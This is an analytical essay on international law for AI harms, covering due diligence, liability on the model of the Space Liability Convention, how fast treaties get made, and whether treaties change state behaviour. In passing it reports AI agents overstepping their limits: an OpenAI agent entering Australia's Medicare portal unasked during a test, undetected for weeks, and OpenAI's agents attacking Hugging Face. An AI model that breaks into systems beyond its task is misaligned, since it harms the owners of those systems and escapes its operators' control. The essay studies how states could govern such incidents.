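Two states can owe a duty of due diligence over the same model. The International Law Commission's commentary makes territory the main test of which state must act, and says that states with jurisdiction over the same activity must each comply. If a US company ran an agent on chips in the Gulf, the country hosting the data centre could not leave the matter to the US government. It might be able to do little more than require the operator to keep records and cut off a dangerous customer, but it would still have to take whatever steps were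 reasonable.

### Whether lost data counts as harm

The 2001 articles cover significant harm to people, property or the environment that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The commission added that limit to exclude harm from policies such as interest rate changes. An AI agent that shut down a hospital's ventilators would cause physical harm, but one that deleted a pension agency's records might cause enormous losses without injuring anyone or breaking a machine. An agent that copied the records would leave them intact.

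Governments disagree about whether to extend the duty to such cases. Costa Rica's official position is that the duty covers non-physical harm, including harm through computer networks. At least a dozen other states, including France, Germany and Japan, regard due diligence in cyberspace as binding. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice needed to support such a duty. UN member states have agreed to only a voluntary norm that they should not knowingly let their territory be used for wrongful cyber operations.

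Scholars are similarly divided. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, contends that states "arguably" must take care to prevent harm from agents developed in their territory, whether through malfunction or misuse. Luo (2026) proposes due diligence as the legal framework for preventing AI-enabled operations that fall short of armed force, and oversight of computing power as the practical tool. Walton's *Duties Owed* applies the duty to prevent and redress cross-border harm to minor state-sponsored cyberattacks. Opponents reply that these are proposals for new law, because too few states have accepted a binding rule.

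For now, the opponents have the stronger argument on purely digital losses, because customary law needs general acceptance and the state with the most frontier developers has denied that the rule exists. They are less persuasive about an AI agent that causes injuries or damages equipment. Nobody thinks a state needs a new rule for each kind of factory, and a general duty not to harm neighbours does not obviously stop applying because the harm travelled through a cable.

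Even if data counts, a tribunal might exclude many of the losses that follow. A 1931 report on the Trail dispute recommended payment for damaged property but not for local businesses' lost trade or professionals' lost income. Under that approach, a clinic might recover the cost of restoring its files but not the fees it lost while the files were missing.

In the Medicare case, if OpenAI is right that its agent opened no patient records, the actual harm was probably not significant. Australia could instead base its claim on the risk, because the duty begins before any harm occurs and the 2001 articles cover risks with a low probability of disaster. An agent that could run instructions on a national health insurer's server might have done much worse, but Australia would need evidence of what else the agent could have reached.

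### What a state should have foreseen

*Governing AI Agents Globally* also warns that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, whereas agents may act unpredictably. Companies are likely to make the same point in domestic lawsuits, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026). Whether the argument succeeds depends largely on how precisely a defendant must foresee the event. A regulator could have predicted that an agent with hacking skills and internet access might break into something, even though nobody could have predicted that an agent researching medical spending would enter this particular portal.

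International law leans towards a broad view of which risks count. Under the 2001 articles, a risk counts if a properly informed observer could have recognised it, even if the people running the activity did not. The International Court of Justice adds that states must look for the information they need and must not ignore plausible signs of danger just because the science is uncertain.

By June 2026 there was at least one such sign, the hacking ability that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos. This ability showed what models could do on request, but not that they would do it unasked during a test, so the case for foreseeability at that point was reasonable but not strong. It became much stronger in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If another American AI agent entered a foreign government's system today, the US government could hardly call it unforeseeable.

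### How to prove the cause

A state breaches its duty by failing to take care, whether or not damage follows. To obtain compensation, however, the victim must prove "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its loss. OpenAI's records connect the agent to the Medicare portal, but connecting the intrusion to US policy is harder. If a federal rule had required reports within two days of discovery, the warning would have come at least 27 days earlier, but the agent had already entered the portal in June.

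Proof is harder if someone abroad has altered the model. Suppose a company in one country publishes an open-weight model, and a criminal in a second removes its safeguards and uses it to disable a hospital in a third. The second country has its own duty to control the criminal. Under the climate opinion, other causes do not by themselves excuse a state that contributed to the damage, but the victim must still prove the causal link.

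A court would ask how much difference the model made. Suppose such attacks succeed 20% of the time without a model and 50% of the time with the altered one. The model then accounts for 30 of every 50 successes, or 60%. But if another freely available model would have raised the success rate to 45%, this release accounts for only five of every 50, or 10%. In the second case, the victim would probably fail to show a direct and certain link between the release and the harm, even with proof of which model the criminal used.

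Australia would also need somewhere to bring its claim. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states consent, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s. Australia could lawfully retaliate in proportion to a breach, for example by suspending an obligation it owed to the United States, but it is unlikely to retaliate against its main ally over a small test file. On the known facts, Australia has a reasonable diplomatic complaint about the missing reporting law but a weak claim for compensation.

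### Cosmos 954 and liability without fault

Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object causes on the ground, and the victim does not have to prove carelessness. The duty also applies when a private company launches the object from that state's territory.

On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Nobody was hurt, but the search and clean-up cost Canada almost C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, counting only the extra costs it could tie directly to the satellite. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and a fifth of the total cost, without admitting liability. Because of the settlement, no tribunal decided whether clean-up costs counted as damage under the convention. The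 same question would arise over the cost of investigating and repairing the Medicare portal.

Even partial compensation could lead a source state to take precautions. In the earlier example, a state declined a precaution that cost 4 because it would prevent only 3 of harm at home, while the other 7 fell abroad. If the state expected to pay for more than 1 of those 7, or about 14%, the precaution would be worth taking. A payment of a fifth, the share of its costs that Canada recovered, would be enough. But if poor records meant that victims could trace only half of all incidents to their source, the expected payment would fall to about 11% of the harm, and the state would again decline.

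| Issue | Space Liability Convention | What a comparable AI rule would need |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Any launching state, even for a private launch | A choice between the developer's home state, the host of the chips and the state where the user acts |
| Damage covered | Death, injury and damage to property | A decision on lost data, interrupted services and investigation costs |
| Fault | Irrelevant for damage on the ground | Probably irrelevant when an agent escapes, but harder to ignore when a third party misuses a model |
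| Tracing the source | Tracking data and registers of launches | Logs that link an agent to its operator |
| Deadline for claims | Normally one year from the damage or from identifying the launching state | A period that starts when the victim learns of the incident |
| Disputes | A claims commission, whose decision binds only if both states agree | A body with binding powers, plus insurance or a fund |

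Who should pay is the most contentious choice. A satellite's launching states never change, but thousands of people may alter an open-weight model after its release. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would make the original developer strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from altered versions. A treaty could require the developer's home state to guarantee those payments. Victims would then have someone to claim from, but developers might stop publishing models that poorer countries rely on.

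Victims can also sue a company without involving either government. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances without examining a model's inner workings. In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot escape liability by blaming the system. Suing the company is a more realistic way for Australia to recover a modest repair bill than a claim against the United States. But Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, warns that liability rules tied to one territory deal poorly with AI harm that crosses borders. A victim may win at home but be unable to collect from a developer with no assets there, or may sue abroad in a court that does not recognise the loss.

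## Whether agreements can be reached fast enough

Existing law gives a country in Australia's position only a weak claim, so firmer duties would have to come from new agreements. These often take years, because governments must negotiate and adopt a text, and enough of them must then ratify it before it enters into force. Developers will keep releasing models in the meantime, so a rule can be out of date before it binds anyone.

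### How long nine agreements took

The starting dates in the table involve some judgement. For example, the United States submitted a draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1965, but Ireland had proposed the idea in 1958.

| Agreement | What prompted it | Formal talks began | Adopted or opened for signature | Entered into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Fallout from a US nuclear test at Bikini Atoll, March 1954 | October 1958 | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 |
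| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | No single event; China's first nuclear test in October 1964 added urgency | August 1965 | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No single event; Iraq's chemical attacks in the 1980s added urgency | 1980 | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | Research in 1974 that linked industrial chemicals to ozone loss | January 1982 | 22 March 1985 | 22 September 1988 |
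| Nuclear accident notification convention | Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | 21 July 1986 | 26 September 1986 | 27 October 1986 |
| Montreal Protocol | Report of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, May 1985 | December 1986 | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | No single event; the end of the Cold War made it possible | January 1994 | 10 September 1996 | Not in force |
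| Council of Europe AI convention | No single event | April 2022 | 17 May 2024 | Needs five ratifications |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Covid-19, which the WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020 | February 2022 | 20 May 2025 | Not in force; needs 60 ratifications |

For the treaties in the table, the median time from the start of formal talks to a finished text was about 34 months. The times ranged from two months for the nuclear accident convention to almost 13 years for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Well-known treaties are a biased sample, because talks that failed left no treaty to list. For instance, governments spent more than six years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. A new negotiation on AI will therefore probably take longer than the table suggests, unless something sets it apart from the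 typical case.

How quickly a treaty takes effect depends heavily on which states must ratify it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect in two months because it needed ratification only by the three governments that had negotiated it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not taken effect because it needs ratification by 44 named states, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. An agreement on reporting AI incidents could require only a few ratifications, since even a few parties gain from warning each other. A treaty limiting frontier AI development would achieve little without both the United States and China, so it would have to require both to ratify, and either could then delay it indefinitely.

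### Chernobyl and the five-month treaty

When a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose it. On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to convene experts to draft two treaties, one on giving notice of nuclear accidents and one on emergency aid. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on both texts by 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

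The first treaty, reprinted in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and affect another country's safety. It covers reactors, fuel plants, waste sites and nuclear power sources in space, including those run by private companies under a party's jurisdiction. The responsible government must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the states that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then send and keep updating the information they need to protect people, such as the likely cause, the weather and radiation measurements. Each party must also name a contact point that is always available.

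The US-China channel on AI still lacks most of these details. But the convention has weaknesses too. It sets no deadline in hours, and a party can opt out of binding dispute settlement.

Much of the speed came from work experts had done before the accident. In June 1982 an IAEA group recommended that neighbouring countries arrange in advance how to report nuclear emergencies. Experts from 19 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in May 1984 to work out the details, which the agency published as *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). The guidelines defined a reportable event as a release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The treaty uses almost the same words and takes much of its list of required information from the guidelines. Governments needed five months to turn a prepared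 text into a treaty, but the whole process took 51 months from the 1982 meeting.

The convention also required little of the states that signed it. None had to close a reactor or admit inspectors, and the American and Brazilian experts welcomed the absence of new costs. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported that countries with nuclear power also had a motive to sign, because they wanted to restore public confidence in it.

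Negotiators left out provisions that threatened to delay agreement. China, Ireland, Greece and others wanted a duty to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but the text only permits such reports. The five nuclear powers promised to make them voluntarily. Austria's expert regretted that the text did not mention governments' responsibility for their people's safety, and wanted the IAEA to take up compensation for victims soon. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today".

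Finally, the convention had a very low threshold for entry into force. A state could bind itself by signature alone if its own law allowed. Three did so on the first day, which was enough to bring the convention into force a month later. The United States also signed that day but still needed the Senate's approval. The convention now has 136 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

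It is less clear whether the convention would have helped in April 1986. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet investigation, said the delay occurred because officials did not grasp the scale of the accident or realise that contamination would cross the border. If he was right, a duty to report would have changed little until they understood what had happened. An AI treaty would face the same problem whenever a company did not know what its agent had done. OpenAI, for example, did not know for weeks after the Medicare breach.

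### Autonomous weapons, from 2014 to 2028

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person making the decision. Renata Dwan told Goldberg that Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, raised concerns about them in 2013 and that governments began to discuss them in Geneva the next year. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

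At a review conference in December 2021, a majority wanted to open negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for blocking those negotiations. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but its account is consistent with those governments' preference for voluntary measures or no new rules. A US proposal to spend two years on a code of conduct won little support, and the conference settled for ten days of talks in 2022.

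Support for a treaty then grew without changing the outcome much. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. China was among nine states that abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

The next review conference opened on 16 November. It could not adopt an agenda that day because Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, join the debate. The United States proposed a five-year process to produce a non-binding instrument, while the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted binding rules within a year. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations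 agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, but they could not overcome the resistance.

Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* reported that countries at the UN talks on autonomous weapons reached a compromise at 4:30 on a Saturday morning. Government experts have until 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* explains that the parties agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations rejected "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. The experts have a clearer task than in 2021, but any party can still block the result in 2028, 14 years after the talks began.

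The consensus rule explains only part of the delay, since the IAEA's experts also worked by consensus in 1986. The larger difference is how much countries would have to give up. A promise to report reactor accidents requires very little, whereas an agreement on autonomous weapons would require Russia and the United States to give up weapons they expect to be useful in war. A treaty to limit frontier AI would require a similar sacrifice from the leading states, so the autonomous weapons talks are the closer precedent for it, while the agreement reached after Chernobyl is closer to a treaty on reporting AI incidents.

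Supporters of a ban could take the issue to another forum. Canada did this for landmines in October 1996, when it invited willing governments to agree on a treaty within about a year. They adopted one in September 1997, and it entered into force in March 1999, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Such a treaty can still change what its members do and may make a weapon less acceptable elsewhere. It would do less for frontier AI, because almost all the developers are in two countries that could stay out.

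### How far AI could move during the talks

One measure of AI progress is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. If that length doubled every four months, it would grow by a factor of about 2.4 in five months, the time between Chernobyl and the notification convention. It would grow by a factor of about 180 in 30 months, the time between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. Over those 30 months, models would go from completing one-hour tasks to completing tasks that take a skilled person more than four working weeks.

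These figures extrapolate a contested trend. Progress could slow if computing power becomes too expensive, or speed up if AI does more of the research. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. If doubling took eight months instead of four, the growth over 30 months would be about 13-fold. Danger also depends on what the tasks are and which safeguards work, so a model that completes tasks ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as dangerous.

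Delay harms some rules more than others. A duty to report when an AI system enters a foreign network without permission would make as much sense for the models of 2029 as for those of 2026, but a fixed compute threshold would not last as well. Scher and colleagues report that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If that continues, then after 34 months of talks, the same amount of compute would achieve what took about 22 times as much at the start, making the limit much looser than when it was first proposed. Governments might also have less time to react to a violation once the treaty was in force.

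### Ways to save time

Negotiators can agree on general duties first and set specific limits later. The Vienna Convention committed governments to research and cooperation on the ozone layer but did not require them to cut any chemical. Governments added cuts in the Montreal Protocol, after less than ten months of formal talks. The convention was not yet in force, but governments already had scientific contacts, a secretariat and a forum.

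Governments can also agree on a framework and then stall on binding commitments. They adopted a framework convention on climate change in 1992, but its first protocol with binding emissions cuts, agreed at Kyoto in 1997, did not enter into force until 2005. An AI framework would be most useful if it set a date for the first protocol and named who would draft it.

The Montreal Protocol also lets its parties tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without each country ratifying the change. They try for consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority with enough support among both rich and developing countries can bind all parties. Changes that add new chemicals need ratification. The parties made changes of both kinds in London on 29 June 1990. The tighter limits took effect after about eight months, and the controls on new chemicals took effect after about 25 months.

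For AI, the same method could let parties lower a compute threshold as training becomes more efficient. They would not have to wait for ratification, but they would still have to agree on the right number. The United States and China are unlikely to let other states outvote them on how they train models. MIRI's draft treaty partly avoids this problem, because its emergency changes lapse unless both governments agree.

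Another method binds countries unless they object. The WHO's members amended its health regulations in June 2024, and the amendments took effect for most of them in September 2025, while the Pandemic Agreement still needed ratifications. The method is fast for states that are willing or indifferent, but it does not bind a state that rejects the amendments, as the United States did.

Governments can also apply a treaty before it enters into force. Several offered to do this with the Chernobyl conventions, and the IAEA said in its *Arrangements for Provisional Implementation of the Conventions Adopted at the Special Session* (1986) that it could begin its part at once. Doing so saved only a month, but provisional application can last much longer. Governments applied the main agreement on world trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the 1990s. But a state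 can usually leave a treaty it applies provisionally more easily than one it has ratified. Russia applied an energy treaty provisionally for years and then stopped in 2009.

Some binding agreements do not need ratification. The US-Soviet hotline memorandum and the Incidents at Sea Agreement both took effect on the day they were signed. A US president can make such an agreement without the Senate if it stays within the president's existing powers. That might be enough to set up a channel for governments to communicate about incidents, but requiring companies to report them would also need domestic law.

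Non-binding texts are faster still. The 16 companies that made the Seoul commitments in May 2024 needed no parliament's consent, and neither did Trump and Xi when they agreed on an AI dialogue. A government that doubts a rule can try it this way and withdraw if it goes badly. That makes non-binding texts useful for developing reporting forms and test methods, but a promise alone is not enough to restrain a race.

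Preparing a text in advance may save the most time, because the work can start before governments agree that they need a treaty. The 1985 nuclear guidelines were not binding, which probably made it easier for 19 states from both sides of the Cold War to write them. Experts could draft a shared form for reporting AI incidents in the same way. The EU's code of practice already contains some of what the form would need, including deadlines, although China and the United States might object to a text written by the EU.

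### Whether only a crisis will produce agreement

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. The treaty that followed Chernobyl supports this view. At the end of the drafting, Ireland's expert said the experts had finished so quickly because the accident had "fully awakened" governments and scientists. Governments could have adopted the same treaty in 1985, when the guidelines were ready, but they did not do so until radiation had crossed their borders.

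Governments can reach agreements without a crisis. The Council of Europe's members adopted their AI convention without any single disaster prompting them, and the comprehensive test ban came when relations between the nuclear powers were unusually good. Governments can sometimes also agree quickly without a catastrophe, as they did on the Montreal Protocol. The ozone hole alarmed people while the protocol was being prepared, but scientists had not yet proved what caused it, and nobody could point to a city it had harmed. Negotiation was also easier because only a few countries made most of the chemicals it restricted, and the largest producer, the American company DuPont, expected to sell substitutes.

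Governments can also be slow to agree in response to a crisis. Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet governments took more than five years after the WHO declared an emergency to adopt the Pandemic Agreement. Even then, they had not settled an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the benefits that come from them, and the agreement could not open for signature until they did. Poorer countries wanted guaranteed access to vaccines, and richer ones worried about the cost to their drug companies. The pandemic had made the need for cooperation obvious, but governments had also learned from it how much they stood to gain or lose from the terms.

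The Partial Test Ban suggests that a crisis can help conclude talks that are already under way. Negotiators had argued since 1958, mainly over how to verify a ban on underground tests. Ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that left underground tests out. Fear of war probably made the leaders readier to settle for less, but the years of talks had already shown them which part they could agree on. After Chernobyl, negotiators also had a prepared text and were willing to drop the hardest questions.

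It is unclear whether the AI incidents of 2026 had a similar effect. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel in September, about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack cannot fully explain the agreement, because Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to restart the talks. The Medicare breach led to an Australian inquiry and an apology, but no treaty.

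Waiting for a larger crisis to prompt an agreement would be dangerous, because nobody can choose how severe the first disaster will be. One that alarmed every government without doing lasting harm might be useful, but supporters of a binding limit fear that the first could be irreversible. A crisis might also increase mistrust if a government mistook an accident for an attack and sped up its own programme.

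Governments can prepare drafts without settling how likely a crisis is. If public attention lasted a year after a serious incident, governments with an agreed definition and a short draft could probably finish a treaty on notification within that year. Governments that started from nothing and took the median 34 months would finish almost two years after attention had faded.

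## Whether agreements have changed what states do

Even a timely agreement is useful only if it changes what states do and that change reduces the danger. A state can sign an agreement and ignore it. It can comply without changing anything because it already did what the rule requires. It can also change its behaviour because of the rule and leave the world as dangerous as before.

If a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁸ FLOP when the largest planned run was 10²⁷, every party would comply without changing what it did. If the limit were 10²⁶, companies in member states would have to shrink their runs, but one of them might move its training to a country outside the treaty. The dangerous model would then exist even though the company's home state had enforced the limit.

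### Why compliance alone proves little

High compliance does not necessarily mean that a treaty changed what states did. International whaling treaties had nearly perfect compliance for much of their history. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala 2000) attributes this to governments setting total quotas that roughly matched what the whaling industry wanted to catch. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had nonetheless falsified its figures. After the Soviet economy collapsed, the Soviet Union's successor states complied with many environmental treaties because their factories were producing less. Poor compliance can be just as misleading. A state that promises to halve its pollution but cuts it by 30% has broken its promise, yet it has done more than a state that promised a 5% cut and delivered it.

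The same caution applies to Biden and Xi's 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was known to want to hand that decision to a machine, so keeping the promise would be weak evidence of their willingness to restrain themselves on AI. The statement may still be useful as reassurance.

In the 1990s some scholars argued that states usually keep their agreements and that punishment has little to do with it. They attributed most failures to vague wording, a lack of money or staff, and events outside the government's control, and they recommended technical help, more openness and better ways to settle disputes. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed that states usually comply but disputed that this shows punishment matters little. They argued that states choose treaties they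 expect to keep, much as a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals can still make few mistakes by switching from Mahler to Haydn. To judge whether a treaty achieved anything, we therefore need to know its depth, which they define as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

A model of two states that each charge tariffs of 100% illustrates why deeper agreements are harder to enforce. If one state breaks a deal to lower tariffs, the other raises its own for a while. Two periods of this punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, and even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how much governments value protection. But the pattern probably holds for AI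 too, and the temptation to cheat on a halt to frontier training might be too strong for any penalty to deter.

Statistics can help separate a treaty's effect from differences between the states that join and those that don't, though researchers disagree about how. Beth Simmons, a political scientist, found that governments that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments abroad were more likely to leave those payments unrestricted. Jana von Stein replied that many of them would have done so anyway, and estimated a smaller effect. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) defends the original finding and points out that a treaty can both attract states already willing to comply and keep them complying when they are later tempted to stop. That seems right, so evidence that willing states are more likely to join doesn't show that a treaty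 is useless.

Long-term trends can also create a false impression of success. Chilton and Posner (2018) warn in *Treaties and Human Rights* that if human rights scores and ratifications both rise for decades, a researcher can easily find a link between them even if the treaties had no effect.

### What the broadest review found

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to assess treaties as a whole. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries. Of these, 82 gave enough detail for their results to be combined, providing 199 estimates covering 53 treaties.

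The outcomes ranged from trade flows to child labour, so Hoffman and colleagues converted each estimate into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). They then compared treaties by subject and design. They had planned several of these comparisons in advance, in a protocol called *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which makes it less likely that they searched the results for a pattern.

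Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects that governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average. The worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which studies associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that they will suffer little for breaking them.

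Outside trade and finance, the only design choice associated with better results was enforcement, by which Poirier and Hoffman mean penalties such as fines on a country or expulsion from the treaty's bodies. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency did not help. Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, and that treaties with fewer than about five countries seemed to do better than those with hundreds. The effects were also larger when researchers measured them at signing instead of after ratification. Poirier thinks negotiations may change behaviour through public attention and contact between officials. Alternatively, governments may sign when they are about to reform anyway.

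These results look bad for most of the AI agreements under discussion. The Manchester Compact relies heavily on transparency and outside checks, and neither the US nor China has announced a penalty for ignoring their incident channel. Finke assumes that great powers that broke a limit on training would suffer only minor material penalties, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The review's evidence suggests that concern for reputation is often too weak to make states comply.

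The review has serious limits, however. A Z-statistic combines the size of an effect with the precision of the measurement. A treaty estimated to improve an outcome by 2%, with a standard error of one percentage point, gets the same score of 2 as a treaty estimated to improve it by 20%, with a standard error of ten points. Economists can study trade between thousands of pairs of countries over decades, whereas very few states have ever tried to build a nuclear bomb. Some of the apparent success of trade treaties may therefore reflect better data.

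Failing to find an effect does not show that there is none. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some kinds of treaty may not have been studied rigorously, which is a more modest claim than the one in either of their titles. The method also works poorly for treaties that nearly every state joins, because few outsiders are left for comparison. Every UN member except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so it is hard to say how children would have fared without it. The same difficulty arises with a treaty as successful as the Montreal Protocol.

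The finding on enforcement also does not show that adding penalties would make a weak treaty work, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. Demena and van Bergeijk (2025) note in *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* that, after almost four decades of study, there is no consensus on how the main factors affect whether sanctions succeed.

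There is also some direct evidence on non-binding commitments. In 2010 the WHO's members adopted a voluntary code to discourage rich countries from recruiting health workers whom poorer countries could not spare. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports interviews in four high-income countries four years later. Most of the people interviewed said that the code had led to no significant change in policy. An earlier round had found much the same after 11 months, so the extra three years seem to have made little difference, although people can be wrong about what influenced a government.

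### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol on ozone is the best evidence that a treaty can change what nearly every country does. In its original 1987 form, it required rich countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. The parties later agreed to stop using them, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in developing ones. They have since phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the protocol controls. A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

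Some of the reduction in CFCs would have happened without a treaty. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and more countries would probably have acted as the science improved. The treaty probably mattered most in developing countries, where people were starting to buy refrigerators and manufacturers could make CFCs cheaply.

Those countries had a strong incentive to free ride on others' restraint. A country that stayed out would still get a healthier ozone layer, and it might attract the factories that members were closing. The protocol dealt with this by banning members from trading controlled chemicals with outsiders. The ban later extended to some products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. An outsider could avoid the ban by showing that it met the same limits as members.

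Such a ban becomes more powerful as a treaty gains members. Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country 5 and its own cut brings it a benefit of 1, so joining leaves it worse off by 4. Its trade in the restricted goods is worth 10, spread evenly across the world. If countries with 20% of the market have joined, staying out costs it 2, so it stays out. Once members make up more than 40% of the market, staying out costs it more than 4, so it does better to join, and each new member raises the cost of staying out for the rest. Barrett's worry about penalties that hurt those who impose them had little force here, because members could buy from one another and the ban protected their own manufacturers from outside competition.

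Poorer countries also had ten extra years to meet the limits, and in 1990 the parties set up a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. Its initial budget was $160 million for three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. The protocol eventually became one of the first treaties ratified by every UN member.

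The most serious known violation of the Montreal Protocol involved CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production of it since 2006. In May 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that its level in the air was falling much more slowly than it should have been. They calculated that annual global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, after 2012. Soon afterwards, foam makers in China told investigators from a campaign group that they were using CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

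A team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol located much of the source in 2019. They traced the gas using air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan and models of the wind. Eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before 2013, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. There were too few stations elsewhere to find the rest.

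China inspected foam factories, closed illegal plants and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about their earlier level, and global emissions had dropped too. Public evidence was apparently enough without trade sanctions, probably because the Chinese government had little interest in defending small companies breaking its own laws. Embarrassing a government into stopping its own secret programme would be much harder.

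### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapon and has its own inspectors. Its parties declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of them. Russia and the United States had owned more than 90% of the total.

The Chemical Weapons Convention was not the only reason states destroyed their stockpiles. The US Congress ordered the destruction of most of the country's chemical weapons in 1985, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deep cuts in 1990. Both were disposing of ageing weapons that they no longer valued highly. But the convention required them to destroy all their chemical weapons and let inspectors observe. It also applied to other countries, including India, which declared a stockpile it had previously denied having.

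Like the Montreal Protocol, the convention restricts trade with countries that have not joined. Its restrictions cover chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses. American chemical companies warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The US Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, five days before it entered into force.

The convention has been less successful against governments that were determined to keep or use chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. In April 2017 sarin killed people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the government responsible. The other parties suspended Syria's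 voting rights in 2021, but Russia had used its veto in the UN Security Council to shield Syria from stronger action. Britain blamed Russia for using a nerve agent in Salisbury in March 2018, which Russia denied. Inspectors had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile less than six months earlier.

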